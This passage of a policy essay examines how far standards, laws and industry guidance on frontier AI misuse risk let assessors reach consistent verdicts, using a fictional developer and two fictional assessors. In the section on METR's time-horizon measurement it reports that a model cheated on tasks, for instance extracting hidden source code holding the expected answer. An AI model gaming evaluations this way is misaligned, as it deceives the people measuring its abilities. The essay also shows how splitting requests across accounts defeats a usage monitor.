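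NIST's framework groups its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divides each into short outcomes. Barrett and colleagues go through these outcomes and add guidance for developers of general-purpose models. For example, where NIST asks an organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, they ask the developer to set thresholds that would prevent unacceptable risks. Where NIST asks for clear roles, they ask each company in the supply chain to do the risk work it is best placed to do. This would help with a gap in ISO/IEC 42005, under which 500 companies could each assess their own product built on L2 without anyone assessing the total risk.

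Barrett and colleagues give firmer advice on unacceptable risk than the Forum does. NIST's framework already says that development and deployment should stop safely if catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. Barrett and colleagues apply this to the decision to proceed at each major stage, and want thresholds to rule out any substantial probability of a catastrophe that safeguards do not adequately control. They also want developers to keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.

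"Substantial" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, so two companies could follow this advice and reach opposite decisions about similar models. But the profile frames the question around catastrophe, while the Forum's preferred thresholds are based on what a model can do. The profile also gives companies that already use the NIST or ISO/IEC texts a place to record their answer.

### Should companies write their own guidance?

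One argument for the Forum's texts is that they come out quickly. The Forum published 16 briefs and five technical reports in the two years to July 2026, while AI 800-1 stayed in draft. It is fast partly because it has few people to satisfy, whereas a standards committee would have to address objections from a hospital or a consumer group.

A better argument is that insiders know how the work is done in practice. An outsider could have compiled the table of baselines from the companies' published frameworks, but would have had trouble finding out how long a bottleneck assessment takes, or that testers often discover problems with their methods halfway through. A committee without this knowledge could easily require something impractical.

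The members' agreement also carries some weight when it goes against their interests. All six companies have accepted thresholds, and the Forum's guidance calls for a commitment to restrict a model that crosses one without adequate safeguards. But voluntary promises may help the companies avoid legislation, and three of the six had included an exception in case a rival behaved badly.

The main objection to the Forum's texts is that affected groups were absent. Unlike a standards committee, the Forum reaches consensus among six large developers, who could define extreme risk in a way that leaves out the extortion gangs without hearing from any of the gangs' victims. Smaller developers also had no vote, even though they may be unable to afford the most convincing tests.

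The Forum consults outside experts, and their advice has probably improved the texts on biology. But the Forum chooses the experts, and readers can't see what they disagreed with. Anyone can compare NIST's two drafts and see that NIST removed the threshold practice. The Forum publishes only finished texts, so the public wouldn't know if a member had asked unsuccessfully for a stricter threshold. ISO and IEC also keep their working documents private, but their committees must respond to every comment, and some records show which countries objected.

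The Forum does not claim that its briefs are standards, which is a fair reply to much of this criticism, but some of its members now want to go beyond guidance. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the regulator that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The body would set rules for testing and incident reporting, and qualifications for independent auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relayed The Information's report.

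*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House reportedly told them to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved. Without a government supervisor, the planned authority differs from the brokers' regulator in the most important respect. The brokers' regulator is private and industry-funded, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules after inviting public comment.

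## Would two assessors using these texts reach the same verdict?

Two assessors using these texts would not reliably reach the same verdict. If a model is far from the limit of what its developer would accept, almost any sensible assessment will give the same answer. Near the limit, the answer depends on choices that NIST, ISO/IEC and the Frontier Model Forum leave to the assessor. A fictional test shows how much those choices matter, and two studies from 2026 show the same problem in real measurements.

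### Iyer and Novak assess L2

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, had wanted to offer the whole of L2 to anyone with an account, with refusals and account monitoring as the only safeguards. It hires two assessors, Iyer and Novak, who both know cybercrime well and never speak to each other. Both follow the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, record everything that ISO/IEC 42005 lists, and read the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They also use the same formula for the yearly losses that L2 would add to the $300 million that extortion gangs already cause:

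added losses = $300 million × (hours per attack now ÷ hours per attack with L2 × growth in the number of gangs − 1)

Iyer calculates $300 million × (85 ÷ 80 × 1 − 1), or $19 million, and advises Larkfield to go ahead. Novak calculates $300 million × (87 ÷ 77 × 1.03 − 1), or $49 million, and advises against it. They made five different choices, again with invented figures:

| Choice | Iyer | Novak | Iyer's result if she changed only this choice |
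|---|---|---|---|
| Threat profile | Existing gangs attack more often | The same, and 3% more gangs appear | $28 million |
| Baseline | 85 hours per attack | 87 hours per attack | $26 million |
| Effort to draw out L2's best performance | Two weeks | Eight weeks, which saves gangs two more hours | $27 million |
| Scoring | Work with any error doesn't count as finished | A few errors are acceptable, which saves one more hour | $23 million |
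| Tolerance | $30 million | $15 million | $19 million, which is now too much |

None of the first four choices would raise Iyer's estimate above $30 million by itself, but any two of them would. So neither Novak nor Iyer can show Larkfield a single mistake that explains the difference. Novak's choices all happen to raise the estimate, while a third assessor's might partly cancel out. But of the 16 possible combinations of those four choices, 11 put the estimate above $30 million and five leave it below.

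A sixth choice, which neither of them made, was to double the estimate as a margin of safety, as Larkfield had done with its own. Doubling would have raised Iyer's figure from $19 million to $38 million, and she would have agreed with Novak.

### Why both are following the guidance

As one possible way to build an estimate, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes three ways a model could increase cybercrime. Automation lets each attacker attempt more attacks, attainment makes more attacks succeed, and accessibility lets more people attack. Iyer has test results on automation but no solid evidence on the other two, so she leaves them out. Novak thinks that leaving out newcomers amounts to assuming there will be none, so he asks several experts and uses their median estimate of 3%. Both can explain why their threat profile has adequate coverage, which is all the suggested records require.

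The institute tells developers to account for tools "already available to threat actors" in the baseline, but Iyer and Novak interpret "available" differently. Iyer counts the full effect of the rival's model because it is on sale. Novak finds out that the rival has been closing gangs' accounts, and concludes that a typical gang gets only part of the benefit.

The institute has plenty of advice on getting the best performance out of a model. For example, testers should practise on a separate set of similar tasks and allow for improvements that people will discover after release. The institute doesn't say when testers have done enough, but it suggests matching the cost of a test to what an attacker might pay. Iyer reasons that a gang of modest skill would give up after two weeks. Novak replies that only one gang has to find the trick, because it can sell it to the others.

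Scoring can change a result more than anything else. In the assessors' uplift studies, volunteers compile a file on a fictional company. Iyer makes them correct every error before she stops timing them, but Novak doesn't, because gangs can use files with errors in them. The institute notes that in some kinds of misuse an attacker can try many times, while in others each attempt has to be accurate. When testers run a task repeatedly, the institute suggests combining the runs by taking a majority vote or, if the tester can verify success, the best outcome. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its tries and gets five tries at each task. It completes 83% of the tasks (1 − 0.7⁵) if one success is enough, but 16% if at least three tries must succeed.

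Iyer accepts the $30 million tolerance that Larkfield's managers proposed. Novak halves it because the victims never agreed to bear any of these losses. The guidance refers only to the organisation's own tolerance, and both figures fit that description.

ISO/IEC 42005 doesn't bring the two assessors' verdicts closer. Both can complete every part of the impact assessment, including listing the extortion victims as interested parties, and an auditor would find both sets of records in order.

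Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harm depends on the model and also on how the testers prompted it, how they scored its answers, which threat they had in mind and how they chose the test cases. Changing any of the testers' choices can change the measured rate for the same model.

### How much a threshold would help

The Forum's preferred approach, a capability threshold, would settle part of the dispute. Suppose Larkfield had committed to a threshold of 77 hours per attack, and Iyer measures 75 hours for the unprotected model and Novak 72. They would then agree that L2 needs safeguards, but they would still have to decide whether refusals and monitoring are enough, which depends on the estimates they disagree about.

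Larkfield could also have fixed more of the method before hiring anyone. If it had specified Iyer's threat profile and baseline, her estimate would have been $19 million and Novak's $31 million, still on either side of its $30 million tolerance. If it had also specified her scoring rule, Novak's estimate would have fallen to $27 million, and both would have been under the tolerance. Novak would still have advised against the release unless Larkfield had also required him to use its tolerance instead of his own.

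A standard could fix the threat profile, the baseline and the scoring rule, since this requires agreement more than new science. How much effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance would be harder to standardise, because testers who stop looking can't know what they would have found next. In real tests the gap could be much wider than two hours.

### A laboratory trial with two readings

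Real assessors can disagree even when they have the same data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no chatbots. The others could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off.

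The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Iyer could reasonably cite this as evidence that the chatbots made no detectable difference.

Novak would look at the rest of the paper. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis pooling the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that chatbots raised the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a modest handicap, no effect, or more than double the success. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.3, with a similar interval. The estimated probability that chatbots help at all was 86% for the typical task and 78% for the core sequence.

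The planned comparison deserves more trust in principle, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can unintentionally settle on one that gives an interesting answer. But here it had very low statistical power. The researchers designed the trial expecting about 19% of the group without chatbots to finish. At the rate they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

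Even the choice of whom to count changed whether one result was statistically significant. In the cell culture task, 69% of all participants with chatbots succeeded, against 55% without, a difference that just missed the usual cut-off for significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). Counting everyone preserves the benefit of randomisation, while counting only regular attenders comes closer to measuring what the tools do for someone who persists, as a determined attacker would.

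Hong and colleagues say their result may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, partly because models and users' skills are changing. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so it gives an assessor little evidence that a model released in late 2026 is either safe or dangerous.

### From 11 hours to more than 270

In June 2026 a scoring rule changed one result more than twentyfold when METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need rather than how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It measures general ability at long tasks and does not directly measure misuse. OpenAI assesses dangerous capabilities separately and treats Sol as highly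 capable in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| What METR did with cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
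|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. There is a case for each treatment. Counting a stolen answer as a failure makes sense because the model has not done the task, but this may understate its ability, since it may well have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

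The same question would be harder for an assessor of misuse, because criminals don't care whether a model follows the rules. If L2 got into a practice network by exploiting a bug in the test software, Novak might call that hacking, and Iyer might reply that a real company's network doesn't have that bug. They would probably have to read the records of individual attempts to settle this, and some cases would still be arguable.

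METR still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a sensible way to use weak evidence, but another evaluator without those scores could not have repeated the reasoning. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

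### A statistical rule for crossing a threshold

An obvious remedy is to write the decision rule before the test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them from Amazon, does this for uplift studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The 527 non-expert participants wrote plans that nobody carried out. Some had a model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

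The core criterion for "material uplift" is a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale's length, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10, on at least one measure of quality. Both conditions must hold for people who started with the model and for people who revised with it. Before declaring uplift overall, Gupta and colleagues also require the model to pass further tests, such as having experts rate its instructions as good as an expert teacher's.

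This improves on Iyer and Novak's situation, because two teams with the same scores would reach the same verdict and a company couldn't adjust the rule after seeing a result it disliked. The framework also calls for another expert when two experts' scores are far apart.

But the cut-offs were matters of judgement, and Gupta and colleagues chose some of them after discussion with their experts. The 10% rule can miss large relative increases when success is rare. If experts thought a plan's chance of success had risen from 1% to 10%, the tenfold increase would not count because it is only nine percentage points, whereas a rise from 50% to 60% would. For catastrophic risks, the tenfold increase is surely more worrying.

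The rule also corrects for the number of comparisons. If a study makes 20 independent comparisons and the model has no effect, the usual 5% cut-off gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Gupta and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 must pass at 0.25%. This makes real effects easier to miss. A study with 45 people using a model and 90 without it, roughly the group sizes here, would detect an effect of half a standard deviation about 78% of the time with a single comparison, but only about 39% of the time with the correction for 20.

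*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues the opposite, that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It therefore says studies should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and corrections should be lenient. It also recommends equivalence tests, which require the likely range of effects to lie entirely within a limit set beforehand before a model can be called safe. Failing to find a difference is not enough to meet that requirement.

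These approaches could give opposite advice about the same data. Hong's core result, four successes against five, would not count as uplift under a rule that requires a significant increase. But the later estimate for the core sequence had an interval up to 2.35. Under the equivalence approach, the chatbots would pass if the limit were a tripling, but would not have been shown to be safe if it were a doubling. A small or badly designed study benefits the developer under the first approach, which leaves the developer little reason to pay for a bigger one.

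Even with an ideal statistical method, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Kaur calculates how far a clean result, with no harmful answers, should change an assessor's mind about whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts or 0.5%. A clean result on 458 independent prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of what they were. If Iyer starts with odds of 1 to 10 for the higher rate, she ends at 1 to 100. If Novak starts at even odds, he ends at 1 to 10 and would need about 915 clean answers in total to agree with her. How low the odds need to be depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model.

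When harms are rare, a run of 520 prompts with no failures does little to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Kaur argues that below a certain rate, testers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. This may apply to attacks that work only when a skilled person pursues them for weeks.

Gupta and colleagues' framework also leaves the choice of baseline to judgement. Their comparison group had a search engine but no AI, so the comparison measures what the model adds to ordinary public tools. An assessor who follows NIST's advice to count existing models would need a different comparison group and might find much less uplift.

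### When the user can set the level

A standards expert might argue that a standard on misuse risk need not supply a number, because established risk standards don't either. ISO 14971, on managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify levels. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, lets each organisation decide which risks it will accept. Companies have used both for years.

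The reply is a good one, but the arrangement depends on things that frontier developers mostly lack, one of which is a dependable measurement. A standard for testing steel can describe how to pull a bar apart and let the engineer decide how strong the steel must be, because two laboratories will get nearly the same result. Any disagreement is then about the engineer's requirement, which everyone can see. With L2, the measurement and the tolerance are both loose, so a reader who sees "within tolerance" can't tell which of them produced the answer.

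It also helps if someone else can challenge the level. Regulators in many countries review the risk files of higher-risk medical devices and can refuse approval if the maker's criteria are too lax. None of the three texts gives anyone that role for Larkfield's $30 million. A company that accepts a weak password policy will suffer some of the damage itself, though its customers may suffer too, whereas Larkfield would bear almost none of the gangs' $19 million or $49 million.

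A tolerance set by the developer could still work reasonably well for the extortion gangs if Larkfield published it along with the method behind it. Gangs attack often enough for insurers and the police to count the losses. If Iyer was wrong, the error would probably appear in the figures within a year or two, and Larkfield could restrict L2 and correct its method.

That correction would not be available for a pandemic. Suppose a company's tolerance let it release a model that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year. After 20 years, the company would still have a 99.8% chance of a clean record, so its record would look no different from that of a competitor whose tolerance was a hundred times lower.

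## Which laws and codes already lean on such texts?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to explain how they use standards in managing catastrophic risk. However, no recognised standard yet explains how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The European Union lets developers rely on a code of practice until suitable standards exist. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that outside auditors would examine their safety controls. None of these arrangements sets an acceptable level of risk.

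| Arrangement | Applies from | Who sets the thresholds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | The state attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028, for frameworks and audits | The developer | An auditor hired by the developer, then state officials |
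| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | The developer, which must justify them | The European Commission's AI Office |
| White House accord | September 2026 | The accord doesn't mention them | An auditor or evaluator chosen by the developer |

### The clause in SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer of L2, has yearly revenue of $600 million and qualifies as a large frontier developer.

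Larkfield would find little to incorporate. NIST's misuse guidance is still a draft, the international standards don't cover testing for dangerous capabilities, and "industry-consensus best practices" most naturally means the Frontier Model Forum's preliminary briefs. Larkfield could truthfully write that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, uses capability thresholds as the Forum recommends, and has read NIST's draft, but a reader would still not know what test result would keep L2 off the market.

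Larkfield only has to describe its approach, so it could probably also write that it found no suitable standard and explain why. In 2025, a duty to follow standards would have been worse than this apparent loophole, because the only standards available were about management. The loose wording also lets the clause cover better standards when they appear, without an amendment.

California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer in the state's frontier AI law to reflect "widely accepted national and international standards", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Those definitions determine which companies the law covers, but not how much risk a company may accept.

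### What New York added

New York's legislators took their list of framework requirements and their definition of catastrophic risk from California, as the law firm Cooley explained in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They require slightly more detail, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

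Larkfield's voluntary promises therefore become enforceable, but Larkfield still writes them and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The new state office that administers the law can make rules to implement it, so it might specify which standards a framework should address.

New York and Illinois settled what to compare a model with, a question the Forum's members could not resolve. In both states, a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that anyone can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. If three chatbots already explain a dangerous procedure that no book or website describes, the maker of a fourth can't claim the exemption by pointing to them. This prevents risk from rising gradually as each new model is compared with earlier ones, at least for information. Legislators didn't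 say what to compare a model with when it helps someone carry out a procedure, for example by spotting a mistake at the laboratory bench.

The definition limits catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Like the Forum's description of a catastrophe, it leaves out the extortion gangs, whose damage is spread over many attacks.

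### What would an Illinois auditor audit against?

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. New York's legislators had included a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require confidentiality, ban note-taking, or make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of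 the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's provisions on frameworks and transparency. Those provisions require the developer to write a framework on ten subjects and follow it, so the auditor would mostly check whether Larkfield kept its own promises.

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that AI audits involve verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". But the NYU center says that the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework and does not evaluate the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The NYU reading fits the law better, because the law's list of what the report must contain doesn't include whether safeguards work. A developer could still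 bring effectiveness into the audit by promising it in its framework, so how much an auditor can find out depends on how the developer words its promises.

| Promise in Larkfield's framework | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| "We may consult outside experts on biological risk." | Nothing, because Larkfield keeps this promise whatever it does |
| "A safety committee reviews test results before every release." | Whether the committee met and saw the results |
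| "We will restrict L2 if novices succeed at a laboratory task more than twice as often with it as without it." | Whether Larkfield ran the study, what it found, and what it did next |
| "Our safeguards are effective." | Little, without an agreed test of effectiveness |

The third promise is the best of the four, but Larkfield could keep it and still release a model that exceeds its own risk threshold. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without L2 and 30% succeed with it, so the model triples their chances. If Larkfield tests 20 people with the model and 20 without, there is about a 32% chance that the study will show no more than a doubling. With 200 people in each group, the chance falls to about 4%. An auditor checking whether Larkfield kept its promise would have no reason to object to the smaller study, because Larkfield never said how many people it would test.

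Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where accountants have had decades to agree on methods. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, objected that no such standards exist for frontier model safety and testified that companies cannot hire auditors for audits with no defined method. CCIA (2026), another trade association, asked the governor to veto the bill, citing practical problems with the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to pay for audits, endorsed the bill.

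NetChoice is right about safety tests but much less convincing about the audit the law requires, because checking whether a committee met before each release needs no new science. Auditors will mainly struggle with promises such as the fourth one, and they could say so in their reports.

Another Illinois clause could turn federal guidance into a legal duty. State officials must name federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least as strict as the Illinois rules in certain respects. A developer can choose to comply with one of these instead, but it then breaks Illinois law if it fails to meet the federal text. The ten federal practices on AI incidents from October 2026 would not qualify, because they are voluntary and an eligible text must require independent audits. A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, would treat a developer as having met one of the bill's main duties if the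 developer had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice.

### Europe's stopgap

That code exists because the EU's legal duties were due to apply before anyone could write the standards. The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. The companies must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", although few such protocols existed when the Act became law in 2024. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

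Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, companies are presumed to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models if they follow a harmonised standard that covers them. Until such a standard exists, companies can use the Code of Practice to show compliance, or show it another way. Independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from about 1,000 companies, academics and others. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, then confirmed the Code was adequate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused.

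The Code's chapter on safety and security goes further than NIST's second draft. Each signatory must define "systemic risk tiers" for each of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

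Larkfield might set these tiers for biological weapons:

1. L2 helps novices no more than a search engine does.
2. L2 doubles their success at relevant laboratory tasks.
3. L2 brings them up to the level of a trained technician.

A rival could set its second tier at a fivefold increase. Both companies would be following the Code if they could justify their choices, but they would have to send the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, so its staff could ask why one company tolerates so much more than the other. The public sees less, since companies publish summaries only where that is necessary to deal with the risk. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American auditors and readers of a published framework have no comparable power over a company's choice of threshold.

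The most disputed change between the drafts was about which risks to include. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The final version requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not among the four they must always assess.

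There is a reasonable case for the change. The Act ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one. The drafters had to decide what kind of harm the law was meant to address, and better measurement would not have settled that, because manipulation stayed on the list even though it is harder to test for than discrimination.

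### No order for the European standard

The Code was meant to be temporary, but nobody seems to have started on its replacement. The European Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but does not appear to have requested any for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The Commission made its existing request for standards in May 2023, and the joint committee was still developing them 28 months later, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). At that pace, a new request in January 2027 would not produce a standard before May 2029. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* summary, the Commission could also write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing, late or inadequate, and these would give the same presumption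 of compliance.

Outsiders would also find work on a standard harder to follow than the drafting of the Code. The Commission told a complainant that it could not share the committee's minutes widely, citing data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, said this raised questions about whose interests the participants represent.

### The auditor in the White House accord

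President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page accord is voluntary. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves.

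According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an external auditor is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company called Larkfield flags any account that sends more than 100 suspicious requests a day, and a gang spreads 2,400 such requests evenly over 40 accounts in one day. Each account sends 60, so Larkfield flags none of them. The monitoring is operating as intended, and an auditor who applied the accord literally would have nothing to report.

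An evaluator who tried to get past the monitoring, as Larkfield's red team did, might find the problem in an afternoon. But the accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, so a company could choose an auditor, who would be less likely to find it.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not name a common auditor or testing method. They will meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", so the companies would write the criteria for their own audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that competitors who set standards together can face antitrust problems, and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A recognised standards body with open membership and votes would reduce the antitrust risk, which gives the companies a selfish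 reason to want one.

### Will the laws produce standards or freeze bad ones?

The NYU center thinks the Illinois law will be a "much-needed catalyst" for auditing expertise and methods. The law gives everyone about 18 months to prepare, from July 2026 to January 2028. California has already passed laws, in autumn 2026, creating a process to validate AI auditors, and three large developers are planning a standards authority to set auditors' qualifications. However, a summer of serious incidents would have pushed California and the developers in the same direction, so the Illinois law can't be the only cause.

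The EU AI Act's legal deadline produced a detailed code, with thresholds, within a year of the Act coming into force, while NIST, which had no such law behind it, dropped thresholds from its draft. But the deadline did not produce agreement on where the tiers should be or how to measure them. A legislature can require companies to write down a decision by a certain date, but that doesn't make the measurements behind the decision more reliable.

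The opposite worry is that courts and regulators will treat today's immature practice as the legal measure of reasonable care. New York's legislators came close to endorsing it when they wrote in the act that publishing a framework is already "an industry best practice". The three states also use nearly the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observed, so any weakness in it applies to most of the industry.

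American courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as good enough, though. In a 1932 case, two tugboats each lost a barge in a storm they could have avoided if they'd had working radios to hear the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Larkfield could likewise follow every brief from the Forum and still lose a lawsuit. The duties in New York's act also don't relieve anyone of duties under other laws.

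The danger is greater in Europe because, if CEN and CENELEC approved a weak harmonised standard, a company could rely on it until the Commission withdrew it. That is a good argument for keeping the Code for a few more years. The experts can revise it more easily than a committee can revise a standard, and the AI Office would meanwhile learn which companies' tiers were sensible.

In the United States, the more immediate problem is that the laws encourage vague promises. A company can't break a promise to consider restricting a model, as it could a promise to restrict it at a particular test result. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that New York covers, so lawyers may worry more about the publicity than the fine, but they would still advise companies to write less. The NYU center wants other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework.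 States could start by requiring every promise to be specific enough for an outsider to check, which is possible even while researchers disagree about the tests.

In Illinois, auditors must describe their methods, and from January 2029 the state's emergency management agency must report every year on any changes it recommends to the law. If the agency also asked auditors to list every promise they could not test in the first audits, it would know which standards to ask for first.
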